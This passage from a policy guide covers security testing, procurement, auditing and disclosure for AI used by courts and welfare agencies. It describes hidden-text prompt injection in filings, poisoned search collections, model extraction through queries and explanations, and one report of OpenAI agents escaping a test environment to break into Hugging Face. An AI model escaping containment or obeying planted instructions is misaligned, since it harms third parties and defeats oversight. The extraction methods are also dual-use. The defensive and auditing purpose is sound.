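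| Results on real cases, compared by group | Discrimination | Discrimination hidden by falsified answers |
| Pairs of cases that differ in one detail | Improper reliance on that detail | Details that nobody thought to vary |
| Attacks by testers who revise their attempts | Weaknesses a real attacker might discover | Anything beyond the testers' time, skill and access |
| Comparison of the search collection with official sources | Forged or altered documents | Hostile text in a genuine document |

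CNJ recommends testing both the model and the software that prepares its documents. Its list of things to test includes the places where content is usually hidden in filings, active links, print designed to mislead OCR, and malicious content in the search collection. Testers should adapt the tests to what they discover, and courts should repeat the tests at intervals.

In an adaptive test, the testers begin with an attack that fails and change it until it works or their time runs out. For the benefits office's assistant, they might add a false regulation to a test copy of the collection. If the assistant ignored the regulation because its date seemed too recent, they would change the date and try again. They should work on a copy so that no false regulation reaches a real caseworker.

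The report on such a test should state who the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had and what they tried. A buyer learns much more from "Two specialists failed to alter a decision in ten days, without access to the model's parameters" than from "The system resisted 99% of attacks", because a tester can raise that percentage by adding hundreds of weak attacks.

A flaw found in testing may be hard to repair. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarised an expert workshop on how flaws in AI differ from flaws in other software. Repairing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at ordinary work, or may be impossible. The workshop participants expected organisations to keep some systems in use despite known flaws. Because a repair can make a model less accurate, the agency should repeat its accuracy tests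 after any repair, as well as the attack that succeeded. It should also keep some test cases secret, since a supplier that knows every case can correct those answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

Many local authorities cannot afford such work. Musser and colleagues recommend that governments provide shared facilities for testing AI security or make audits possible. Several councils that buy the same product could share the cost of one thorough test, and each could then check its own settings and document collections.

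### What to demand in the contract

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. If the contract does not give the agency the right to test a model, the supplier may treat a later test as a breach of its terms of use.

CNJ recommends minimum security requirements for future contracts and new systems. They cover most of the document safeguards in its guidance, from text extraction to output filters. Suppliers would also have to document the system's design, keep logs, link each answer to its source, provide for human review and have a plan for incidents. These requirements are good for preventing attacks through filings, but they don't cover the origin of the model's training data or require suppliers to give notice when they change the model.

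In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, a companion to M-25-21, applies to federal agencies' tenders for AI from the autumn of 2025 onward. Contracts should let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system, and suppliers should give notice before adding new AI features. The memorandum also restricts suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, and is meant to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier. It is stronger than CNJ's list on changes after purchase but less detailed on hostile documents.

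The clauses below combine these requirements with what the experiments on poisoning and deception suggest.

| Subject | What the supplier should agree to | What this allows the agency to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agency or its contractor may attack a copy of the system before acceptance and at any later time | Look for weaknesses without breaching the licence |
| Versions | Every output carries a record of the model version, instructions and settings, and the supplier keeps old versions | Repeat a disputed result |
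| Changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or search collection, or immediate notice of an urgent repair | Test again before relying on the new version |
| Data origin | The supplier lists its sources of training data, any outside model it built on, and who wrote or labelled the examples | Judge who could have poisoned the data |
| Auditors | Independent auditors may examine the model's interior, the training records and the people responsible | Check claims that outside testing cannot settle |
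| Flaws | The supplier reports known flaws and attacks promptly and repairs them or accepts cancellation | Avoid paying for a system it can't safely use |

The 30-day period is an example, and a supplier that updates its model every week will object to it. One compromise is to let the agency stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. The clause should cover every change to the model, because a supplier might not consider replacing the underlying model to be a new feature.

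A small supplier often builds on a large developer's model and may not know what data the developer used to train it. The supplier should then have to say so and pass on whatever the developer has published. Admitting this is more useful than giving a general assurance that the data is safe, because the agency then knows to put more effort into testing the model and limiting what it can do.

Many agencies already have contracts without such clauses. For these contracts, CNJ recommends gradual changes in proportion to the risk, so that courts do not have to shut down essential services. An agency could start with the systems that process documents from outsiders and negotiate testing rights when each contract comes up for renewal. Experimental systems may face lighter requirements, but CNJ wants minimum safeguards wherever they process real court data.

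### Trade secrets and access for auditors

Suppliers often object that inspection would reveal their trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern, because access makes model extraction easier, and even ordinary queries can extract personal data from a model's training examples. An agency can address this concern by setting separate rules for what an auditor may see and what the auditor may publish.

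How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied auditors' access to a model, the number of queries they could make and the computing capacity of their auditing software. More queries and capacity helped more than access to the model's interior when auditors measured a difference in treatment between two groups. Interior access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the answer to a different input. Access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit when auditors tried to detect lies by four language models.

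The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a commercial product. Still, an agency can use the results when negotiating with a supplier. If it only wants to compare approval rates, it could accept more test queries instead of the model's parameters. If it suspects that the supplier is falsifying answers, it should insist on access to the parameters.

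An agency could arrange confidential access to a supplier's model by choosing an auditor who has no stake in a competing product and signs a secrecy agreement. The auditor would examine the model on a computer that the supplier or a neutral third party controls, take no copies away, and leave a log of every query. The supplier could check the draft report for trade secrets within a fixed period but could not remove a finding about security or fairness. The agency would receive the full report and decide separately what to tell the public. Parties to a lawsuit may have their own claim to see the evidence.

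A supplier's terms can make outside investigators' access almost useless. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

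A public agency should not accept terms like these for a system that decides whether people receive benefits. It should state the auditor's powers in the tender, so that bidders can include them in their prices and cannot later claim they were unexpected. If no bidder agrees, the agency can still buy a product for work in which nobody gains from a wrong answer, and use a simpler model that it can inspect itself for decisions about people.

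## Deciding how much to publish about a scoring system

An agency that has tested its scoring model still has to decide how much of it claimants, journalists and courts may see. Most agencies that keep a fraud score secret cite security, arguing that fraudsters who know how it works can adapt to it. This argument is much stronger for some parts of a model than for others.

### The case for secrecy

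A fraud score relies on patterns in past cases. If many false claims involved newly opened bank accounts, the model may add points for a new account. A fraudster who knows this can avoid those points by using an older account, even though the claim is still false.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits in Britain, defended its secrecy in a case that ended with the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). DWP worried less about individual cheats than about organised groups, which work faster and on a larger scale. It also argued that criminals can combine harmless-looking details from several sources. Fraud and error cost the British welfare system about £8.3 billion in the year to 2023, and fraud made up 76% of that.

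An agency can reverse a decision to withhold a detail, but not a decision to publish it. If fraudsters learn to avoid being flagged by the score, honest claimants also suffer, because the agency has to check more of them to find the same number of false claims.

### When it pays to change a feature

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem as a game. An authority publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Before the authority applies the rule, each person decides whether to spend money or effort changing some of their details. The authority wants to judge people by their original details, but it sees only the details they have after any changes.

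In the model, acceptance is worth +1 to a person and rejection −1, so a person gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance. Someone with details x will switch to details y only if the rule accepts y and the cost of the change, c(x, y), is less than this gain of 2.

A hypothetical benefits office shows what this means for disclosure. A false claim there is worth £1,000, and a check exposes nine false claims in ten. If the office checks a cheat's claim, he gets £100 on average, so avoiding the check gains him another £900.

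The office checks every claim that scores 50 points or more. It adds 40 points if the claim arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., and another 40 if the bank account is less than six months old. The cheat's claim has both features. Filing in the afternoon would cost him nothing, but getting control of an older account would cost him £1,500.

| What the office publishes | What the cheat does | Score | Result |
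|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Does not know what to change | 80 | Checked |
| Filing time only | Files in the afternoon | 40 | Not checked |
| Account age only | Nothing, because £1,500 is more than £900 | 80 | Checked |
| Both features | Files in the afternoon | 40 | Not checked |

Only disclosing that the system uses filing time helps him. That feature was unreliable even when it was secret, because he might have filed in the afternoon by chance.

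The office has to calculate the cost per claim. A gang that used one older account for ten false claims would pay only £150 per claim, so knowing about the account rule would help the gang. The office could raise the cost again by counting how many claims use the same account.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can easily change a review's length, but removing the web address may defeat the review's purpose. The researchers rated the burden of each change on the spammer, giving easy changes 0.1 and the others 1. A classifier that took these ratings into account outperformed a standard one, even when the spammers adapted only a little and the ratings were partly wrong. The researchers simulated the spammers' reactions and chose the ratings fairly arbitrarily, so the experiment does not show how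 real fraudsters would behave.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced this set-up with a different method. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% when people did, in a test where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that correctly anticipated the gaming reached about 80% for all but the lowest values of one parameter in the cost function. An agency that publishes its model can therefore avoid at least some of the loss in accuracy if it can estimate how hard each change is for people gaming the system.

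Anticipating gaming can be unfair to people who don't adapt. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. If the school wants homes with at least 50 books and expects parents to buy up to 30 more, it can set the minimum at 80. A family with 60 books that buys none will then fail. In a benefits system, the people who don't adapt would include many honest claimants who never read about the score.

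### What a score reveals in use

Secrecy offers little protection if outsiders can query the system and see exact scores. A simple linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a starting value. A score with 12 features therefore has 13 unknown numbers, the 12 weights and the starting value.

If a linear scoring system uses 12 features, an attacker can find its starting value and all 12 weights with 13 queries. The first query sets every feature to zero and returns the starting value. Each of the other 12 sets one feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero, so the increase in the score is that feature's weight. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that randomly chosen inputs work too. The method also works on logistic regression, a common model that turns a linear score into a probability.

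The researchers tried such attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts with Amazon and BigML, two commercial services. They copied one Amazon model with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes, and a BigML model of credit risk with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. The copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tested. When a service returned only a category, without a number, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

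Detailed explanations reveal even more. One common type, a gradient, gives the change in the score for a small change in each feature. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so one explanation reveals them all. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed to copy a small neural network depends on the size of its hidden layer but not on the number of input features. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, their copy of a model that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 when queries returned only the answer.

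These results matter most where outsiders can see a score, for example on a public website. A benefits claimant normally doesn't see the score and learns only whether an investigator calls.

Organised groups can still learn by trial and error. In one case that DWP described to the tribunal, five people falsely claimed £53.9 million in benefits by resubmitting rejected claims until they succeeded. The report of the case did not suggest that they used inside knowledge of DWP's systems. A gang could find a hidden cut-off between £0 and £1,000 of declared earnings to the nearest pound from approvals and rejections alone, using about ten otherwise identical claims and halving the range each time. An agency therefore needs to limit repeated claims even if it publishes nothing.

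### Errors that secrecy hides

The people a score affects are often the best placed to notice a mistake in it. In 2005, a Dutch project called Waterproof compared water consumption with the declared living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* points out that low consumption can also result from using rainwater, living frugally or having a broken meter. A claimant with a broken meter can correct a mistaken inference only if she knows the agency looked at her water use. Claimants may also be the first to notice an attack, for example if poisoned training data makes their group score too high.

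Security engineers prefer systems that remain safe when an attacker knows the design. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, under which everything about a cipher can be public except the key. The principle fits risk scores poorly because the secret that protects a fraud score is its list of features and weights, which is the design itself. A cipher's owner can replace a key in seconds, but to replace the features and weights, an agency would have to find new patterns in its data.

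An agency can still follow the principle more closely by relying on facts that are hard to fake, such as earnings reported by an employer, and by keeping only a few secrets, all of them easy to change.

### SyRI

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a Dutch system for finding possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked.

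1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs for a SyRI project, usually covering one neighbourhood.
2. A government agency replaced names with codes and linked the bodies' files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing and benefits.
3. Software compared the linked data with a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged anyone who reached a preset cut-off.
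4. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined the flagged cases and removed those they considered false alarms.
5. The minister sent the public bodies a risk report on each remaining person or company, meaning that they deserved investigation.

The minister could keep a risk report for up to two years. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk. They could find out only by asking to see the register of reports.

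A coalition of civil liberties groups, a council of benefit clients and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The state refused to disclose the risk model, even to the court, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It said SyRI compared facts using a simple decision tree, not the self-learning methods the claimants suspected.

The court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify new measures. It examined what the secrecy prevented, but did not decide whether people would have adapted to a public model.

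The judges could not check the state's description of the model, since they had no evidence of how it worked. They found it hard to see how someone could defend themselves against a risk report. They also could not rule out discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The analysts' review did not solve this, because their selection method was secret too.

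SyRI had another defect besides secrecy. It could use a great deal of personal data, and no independent reviewer checked beforehand whether a project needed all of it.

The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" of other legal safeguards to make up for it, but it did not say that the state had to publish the model. A full inspection by an independent body might therefore have helped the state's case. The court also refused to order disclosure of the risk models, partly because the claimants could ask for them in a separate administrative procedure. The state kept the models secret, though it lost the use of the system. It announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

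The state had probably overestimated how much it had to protect. Parliamentary papers had already given examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grows very quickly or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood. AlgorithmWatch reports that many of the factors were known or easy to guess.

### The UK welfare models

British decisions have so far allowed more secrecy. DWP uses machine learning to assess requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people waiting for their first regular benefit payment. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who decides whether to approve them.

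In *Department for Work and Pensions* (July 2024), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, allowed DWP to withhold details of its Universal Credit fraud models because releasing them could hinder the prevention or detection of crime. The ICO also found that DWP had released some other information too late.

The tribunal case concerned Jake Hurfurt's April 2022 request for DWP's data protection impact assessments, which examine the risks of processing personal data. Five covered profiling, machine learning or AI in DWP's fraud intelligence service. DWP first refused the request, then released edited versions in February 2023 and more text during the hearing in May 2024. The tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal in March 2026.

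The judges accepted that criminals would use the remaining details, such as how teams work and how DWP shares data. They compared this to a thief preferring an area without security cameras. But they would not give much weight to DWP's own opinion, and they criticised the documents for mixing up risks to claimants' data with risks to DWP's systems.

There was little open evidence of gaming. DWP supplied reports on two large frauds, but neither report suggested that the criminals had used information about its systems. When asked for examples in a closed session, one witness did not know whether any of them involved non-public information. Another knew of several suspected attempts to obtain such information. The tribunal also relied on closed evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

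The ruling only weakly supports withholding information about bias. The tribunal noted that most of the withheld text was about other matters, that staff examined flagged cases, and that DWP did not use protected characteristics such as race or disability when processing data. However, a model that does not use those characteristics can still treat groups differently, because other features may be linked to them.

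Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP also withheld parts of an internal analysis of how its model treated different groups, to stop people from gaming the system. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to withhold error rates. A cheat who learned that the model wrongly flagged older people more often would gain very little, because he would have to pass an identity check with a false age to use that knowledge.

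Openness can also help the agency. After a legal challenge, the campaign group Foxglove obtained an explanation of one DWP algorithm and concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm did not lead to unfair targeting of disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* argues that DWP should have published the information before introducing the system.

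DWP has been inconsistent about disclosing results. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister refused to publish the results of machine learning trials, saying fraudsters could use them. Civil Service World reports that DWP's most senior official nevertheless gave MPs figures on the model's impact. He estimated annual fraud in advances at between £0 and £60 million by 2024-25, down from potential losses of £100 million, although other measures contributed to the fall. It is hard to see how a fraudster could exploit these totals.

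### France publishes a fraud score

France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, has gone much further. Its local offices choose cases to check partly from inconsistencies in their records and partly with a risk score called DMDE, according to Cnaf's description of the model (2026). On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the source code of the version it had just started to use. It had previously refused to release the code of a model in use, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Cnaf presented the change as part of a wider ethics policy in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

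La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is challenging the scoring with other organisations before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It welcomed the publication but said an internal Cnaf study from 2025 had recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, raised similar concerns in April. Its *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) criticised excessive checks on certain groups, loose justifications for treating people differently, and poor evaluation of how automation affects the people it targets.

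Publishing the new model did not settle disputes about the old one. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had requested the 2018 model, which Cnaf was still using at the time of the challenged decision, but had not yet received a reply. An agency should keep every version it has used. Retired models are usually safer to publish, but the agency must first check which of their features the current model still uses.

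In Spain, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) also favoured openness, ordering the government to release the source code of BOSCO, which checks whether people qualify for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, the campaign group that brought the case, had first asked for the code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). The court held that neither security nor intellectual property is an absolute barrier to disclosure. BOSCO applies conditions that the public is already entitled to know, so the argument that disclosure would help people game the system is much weaker than it is for a fraud score.

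### How much to show, and to whom

There are at least seven levels of disclosure, and each audience needs something different, but agencies often treat the decision as a choice between publishing everything and nothing.

| Level | Public | Person affected | Independent auditor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes, with notice that a score led to a check | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
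| Data used | Types and sources | Their own data, with a chance to correct it | All | All data used in the case |
| Error rates | Yes, by group | Yes, by group | Yes, with the underlying tests | Yes, with the underlying tests |
| Features | Those that are costly to fake | Those that mattered in their case, once the check is over | All | Those relevant to the dispute |
| Weights | Only if every important feature is costly to fake | Reasons in words, without exact points | All | Where the dispute depends on them |
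| Code | Retired versions, and the current one under the same condition as weights | Same as the public | All | Where the dispute depends on it |

The information in the top four rows is little help to someone trying to cheat the system, so an agency should publish it by default. Most of it can go in a public register. The agency should decide separately for each model whether to publish the features, weights and code.

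Explanations sent to affected people also reach fraudsters, who can compare their letters. If each letter gave the exact points for three features, four letters could reveal all the weights of a 12-feature score. A letter that said "we checked your claim because your employer reported higher earnings than you did" would give an honest person something to correct and reveal much less about the weights. The reasons given must also be true, but some popular methods for explaining models can produce misleading ones.

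An agency can then decide how much of the lower rows to publish by considering how hard the features are to fake and how much harm a wrong score would cause.

| | A mistake means a phone call or a short form | A mistake can stop someone's income |
|---|---|---|
| **Features are costly to fake** | Publish the features, and the weights on request | Publish features, weights and code |
| **Features are cheap to fake** | Withhold the features and weights, publish error rates and use an outside auditor | Do not let the score stop payments; replace the cheap features or use it only to suggest cases for review |

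The bottom right corner is the hardest case because publication would make the score easy to evade, but secrecy would leave people unable to challenge a decision that might take away their rent money. An agency should avoid such a system. If it cannot replace the features that are easy to manipulate, it can separate them from the rest of the model, publish the rest, and let the secret features add only a few points to the score.

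Agencies should test their estimates of how hard each feature is to change. Fraud investigators could try to change each one in a set of test claims and record the time and money it took. A feature that looks hard to change may be easy for a gang with stolen identities. The agency should repeat the exercise when new tools appear, since software that forges payslips, for example, can make once reliable payslips nearly worthless as evidence.

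### Random checks

An office can publish its whole model and still leave fraudsters unsure whether their claims will be checked, provided it also checks some claims at random. The public can know that the office draws 5% of claims by lot, as long as nobody can predict which ones. The draw works like a cipher key that the office replaces every time.

Random checks work best against organised fraud. Suppose a gang knows exactly how the scoring system works and files 100 false claims that it won't flag. If the office randomly checks 5% of claims, and a check exposes a false claim 90% of the time, each false claim has a 4.5% chance of discovery. The office then has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100, which it can use to search for other claims with the same bank account, address or device.

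A person who files a single false claim for £1,000 still has a 95.5% chance of success. A fine would have to exceed about £21,000 to make that claim unprofitable on average. Against such people, the office has to rely mainly on features that are hard to fake.

Random checks also bother more honest people for each fraud they find than checks based on a score. But they spread the burden evenly and show whether the groups a score targets make more false claims. The claimants in the SyRI case argued that checking mainly poor neighbourhoods uncovers more irregularities there, which then seems to justify the next round of checks. A random sample of the whole population avoids this feedback loop.

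Cnaf's ethics working group discussed the idea in November 2025. According to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025), the Council of Europe has encouraged authorities since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which would mean selecting cases at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. The minutes add that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

An agency could combine the two methods by using the score for most checks and reserving a fixed share for the random draw, and staff would not be able to remove names.

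The random checks would also help show whether publication had led people to game the system, as agencies fear. For example, an office might find 10 frauds in 1,000 random checks of low-scoring claims in the year before it published its model, and 30 in the year after. Such an increase would be unlikely to occur by chance, but a new kind of fraud could have caused it instead. Investigators could compare the 30 claims with the published features, and the office could replace any feature that the fraudsters had learned to fake.

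## Reviewing outputs, keeping records and responding to an attack

As a final safeguard, rules on AI in courts and agencies usually require a person to check the output before anyone acts on it. Judges in England and Wales must review every AI output they use in judicial work, and the Dutch and British governments defended their fraud models by saying that staff examined the flagged cases. This safeguard works only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong output. Experiments suggest that people catch many mistakes but not all, and that the way a system presents its answer strongly affects whether they do.

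### What experiments show about reviewers

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues designed an AI assistant with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County and tested it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant never responds to a claim. Defendants in this court respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff may be the only people who check whether the claim is valid.

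The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked alone, while another saw the assistant's recommendation on each legal requirement, with supporting quotations from the file. The assisted group judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the unassisted group, and took about a quarter less time.

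The gain was uneven. The table shows how many of the invalid claims each group caught, in 204 reviews per group.

| Requirement | Invalid claims | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
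| Proof of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Some of these differences amount to only one or two cases. Reviewers corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that people working alone got right.

The results don't support removing AI from this work. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for the reasons studied, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The students, even those without the assistant, rejected more of the invalid claims than the court had. They also had a checklist and more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case.

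No attacker caused the assistant's mistakes, however. An attacker would try to cause mistakes that a reviewer is likely to accept. Ordinary software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the file before showing it, so the model could not present an invented one. The software could not check whether the quoted statement was true or whether another page contradicted it.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with serving judges, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases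 a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

This is good evidence that an assistant can speed up a court, but weaker evidence about whether judges can catch errors, because a party is unlikely to appeal over a slanted summary that only the judge saw. The training seems useful for security because judges who received it asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify, and more often used the assistant to improve a text.

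Public confidence can't replace this kind of evidence, because an authority could win it with a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm. People considered the algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. Giving a human the final word closed that gap even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, although among some groups of participants it only narrowed the gap.

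### When review becomes a formality

CNJ warns that human review becomes a formality if reviewers cannot trace an answer to its sources. Reviewers also need training to recognise abnormal outputs.

Proper review can take a lot of time. The Los Angeles court sends its staff as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year. At four minutes each, they take 2,000 hours. The research assistants who checked past cases for the study needed about 14 minutes per case, and at that rate the total would be around 7,000 hours. If a court adds a review step without adding the hours, staff will mostly sign off on outputs without properly checking them.

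CNJ Resolution 615/2025 requires judges to verify and critically review what an AI tool produces. An article in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), a volume of Brazilian conference papers, argues that if a hidden instruction succeeds without anyone noticing, this proves that the review did not take place.

The argument that a successful attack proves the judge's negligence is convincing when the judge adopts a manipulated draft without opening the file. It does not hold in every case, because a careful judge could check every statement in a summary, find each one correct and still miss what the summary omits. Treating every successful attack as proof of negligence would also discourage courts from looking for them.

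### Why a missing argument is harder to catch

A reviewer can catch a false statement by checking it against the source. Suppose a 60-page file has a 12-sentence summary, with a page reference for each sentence. At one minute per sentence, the check takes 12 minutes. If one sentence cites page 28 for the defendant's admission of the debt, and page 28 contains a denial, the reviewer will see the error.

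If the summary omits the defendant's argument that the claim came too late, the reviewer won't learn of it from the summary. They would have to read the whole file, which takes two hours at two minutes a page, and then decide whether the argument was important enough to include. Every summary leaves out most of a file, so an omission alone doesn't look suspicious.

Litigants are less likely to notice an argument missing from an internal summary than an error in a published ruling. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, nonexistent allegations and misstated case outcomes. Those litigants could compare the published rulings with the record. Litigants normally can't see an internal summary, and a ruling that doesn't discuss an argument may only look brief.

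A checklist can expose some omissions in a summary. If the summariser must answer "Does the defendant argue that the claim is out of time?", it can leave out that argument only by falsely answering "no", which a clerk can check by searching the defence. The Los Angeles assistant worked this way. A checklist does not help with an unusual argument that nobody thought to include.

Having reviewers work from the original document may also help. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting can also miss a passage, but the reviewer can still read it in the document.

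A court can test how well its reviewers catch omissions by planting some. For example, it could remove one important argument from each of 40 summaries of closed cases and give them to clerks who don't know which summaries it altered. If the clerks notice ten, the court can estimate that review catches roughly a quarter of such omissions, with a plausible range of 14% to 40%. The court would learn much more from this test than from requiring a clerk to approve every summary.

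### The audit trail

When review fails, the court needs records to work out what happened. A court that kept only the summaries, like the one with the hypothetical petition summariser, could not tell whether white text in a petition had reached the model.

CNJ recommends that courts keep the following details for any suspected incident. Courts will have most of these details only if the software records them routinely, because nobody knows in advance which summary will matter.

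| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Source document | Find the filing that carried the suspect text |
| Hash of the relevant passage | Show that nobody has changed the passage since |
| Version of the model and of the court's standing instructions | Rerun the request on the same system |
| Settings | Reproduce the conditions, including how much randomness the model used |
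| Inputs | See exactly what the model received |
| Outputs | See exactly what the judge or clerk received |
| Filters triggered and alerts issued | Learn which defences worked and whether anyone ignored a warning |
| User and context of the request | Ask that person what they did with the answer |

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text or file it was made from. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly write a different text that matches it. If the hash of a passage today matches the one recorded in March, the passage is the same as it was in March.

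A hash does not show who wrote a passage or whether it was hidden. Extracted text has the same hash whether it was white or black on the page, so the court should also keep the original file and hash that. It should store the hashes where the people who manage the files cannot edit them, because someone who could edit both could change a file and replace its hash to match.

Hashes can also help find other cases. If a firm pasted the same hidden sentence into 300 petitions, and the software extracts that sentence as a separate passage each time, a search for its hash will find all of them. Changing one letter in each copy would defeat that search, so investigators should also look for similar wording.

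CNJ's list should also include a record of what the reviewer did. If such a record showed that a clerk approved 200 long summaries within ten seconds of opening each one, the court would know that the clerk had not properly reviewed them.

Agencies can also easily lose track of which tool produced a piece of information. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes how inaccurate intelligence contributed to a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in England in 2025. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later wrote that an erroneous result about a match against West Ham had come from Microsoft Copilot, not from a Google search, as the force had previously understood.

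An audit trail collects sealed evidence, personal data and copies of hostile text in one place, so the court needs to restrict access to it and keep its AI tools from reading it. Deleting the trail too early is also risky, because the law may require the court to keep it for only a few months, while a person may have years to challenge the decision.

### AI-drafted police reports

Some suppliers deliberately keep fewer records. Axon, a US company that makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses a language model to draft a report from a camera's audio. The officer then edits and signs the report.

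In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Draft One for not keeping the AI's first draft. Once an officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written and which the officer had. If the report contradicted the video, the officer could blame the software, and a defence lawyer could not test that claim.

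Axon replied that it had designed the tool this way on purpose. A product manager said the company did not want to create more disclosure problems for police departments and prosecutors. Axon also stresses that officers must review and sign their reports, and the original recording normally remains available as evidence.

The worry about extra work has some basis. Calder and colleagues describe a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary in England of a tool that drafted witness statements. Police had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, which added to the workload of the disclosure officer and the prosecutors. If a draft contained an invented detail that was later corrected, a defence lawyer could also suggest that the witness had originally given a different account.

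The same trial shows why keeping the drafts matters. One generated statement said a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. If the police had deleted that draft and the officer had missed the error, the invented description would have looked like the witness's own words. The researchers also warn that software may omit swear words that help to prove an offence, or make two officers' statements nearly identical, which could look like collusion.

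Axon's argument supports making disclosure easier more than it supports deleting drafts. Storing a few pages of text costs almost nothing, and ordinary software can mark every difference between the first draft and the final report. Deleting the draft leaves a gap in the record that hurts the defendant.

A California law, SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. Each report written with AI must disclose that fact and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must also record who used the program and which video or audio went into it.

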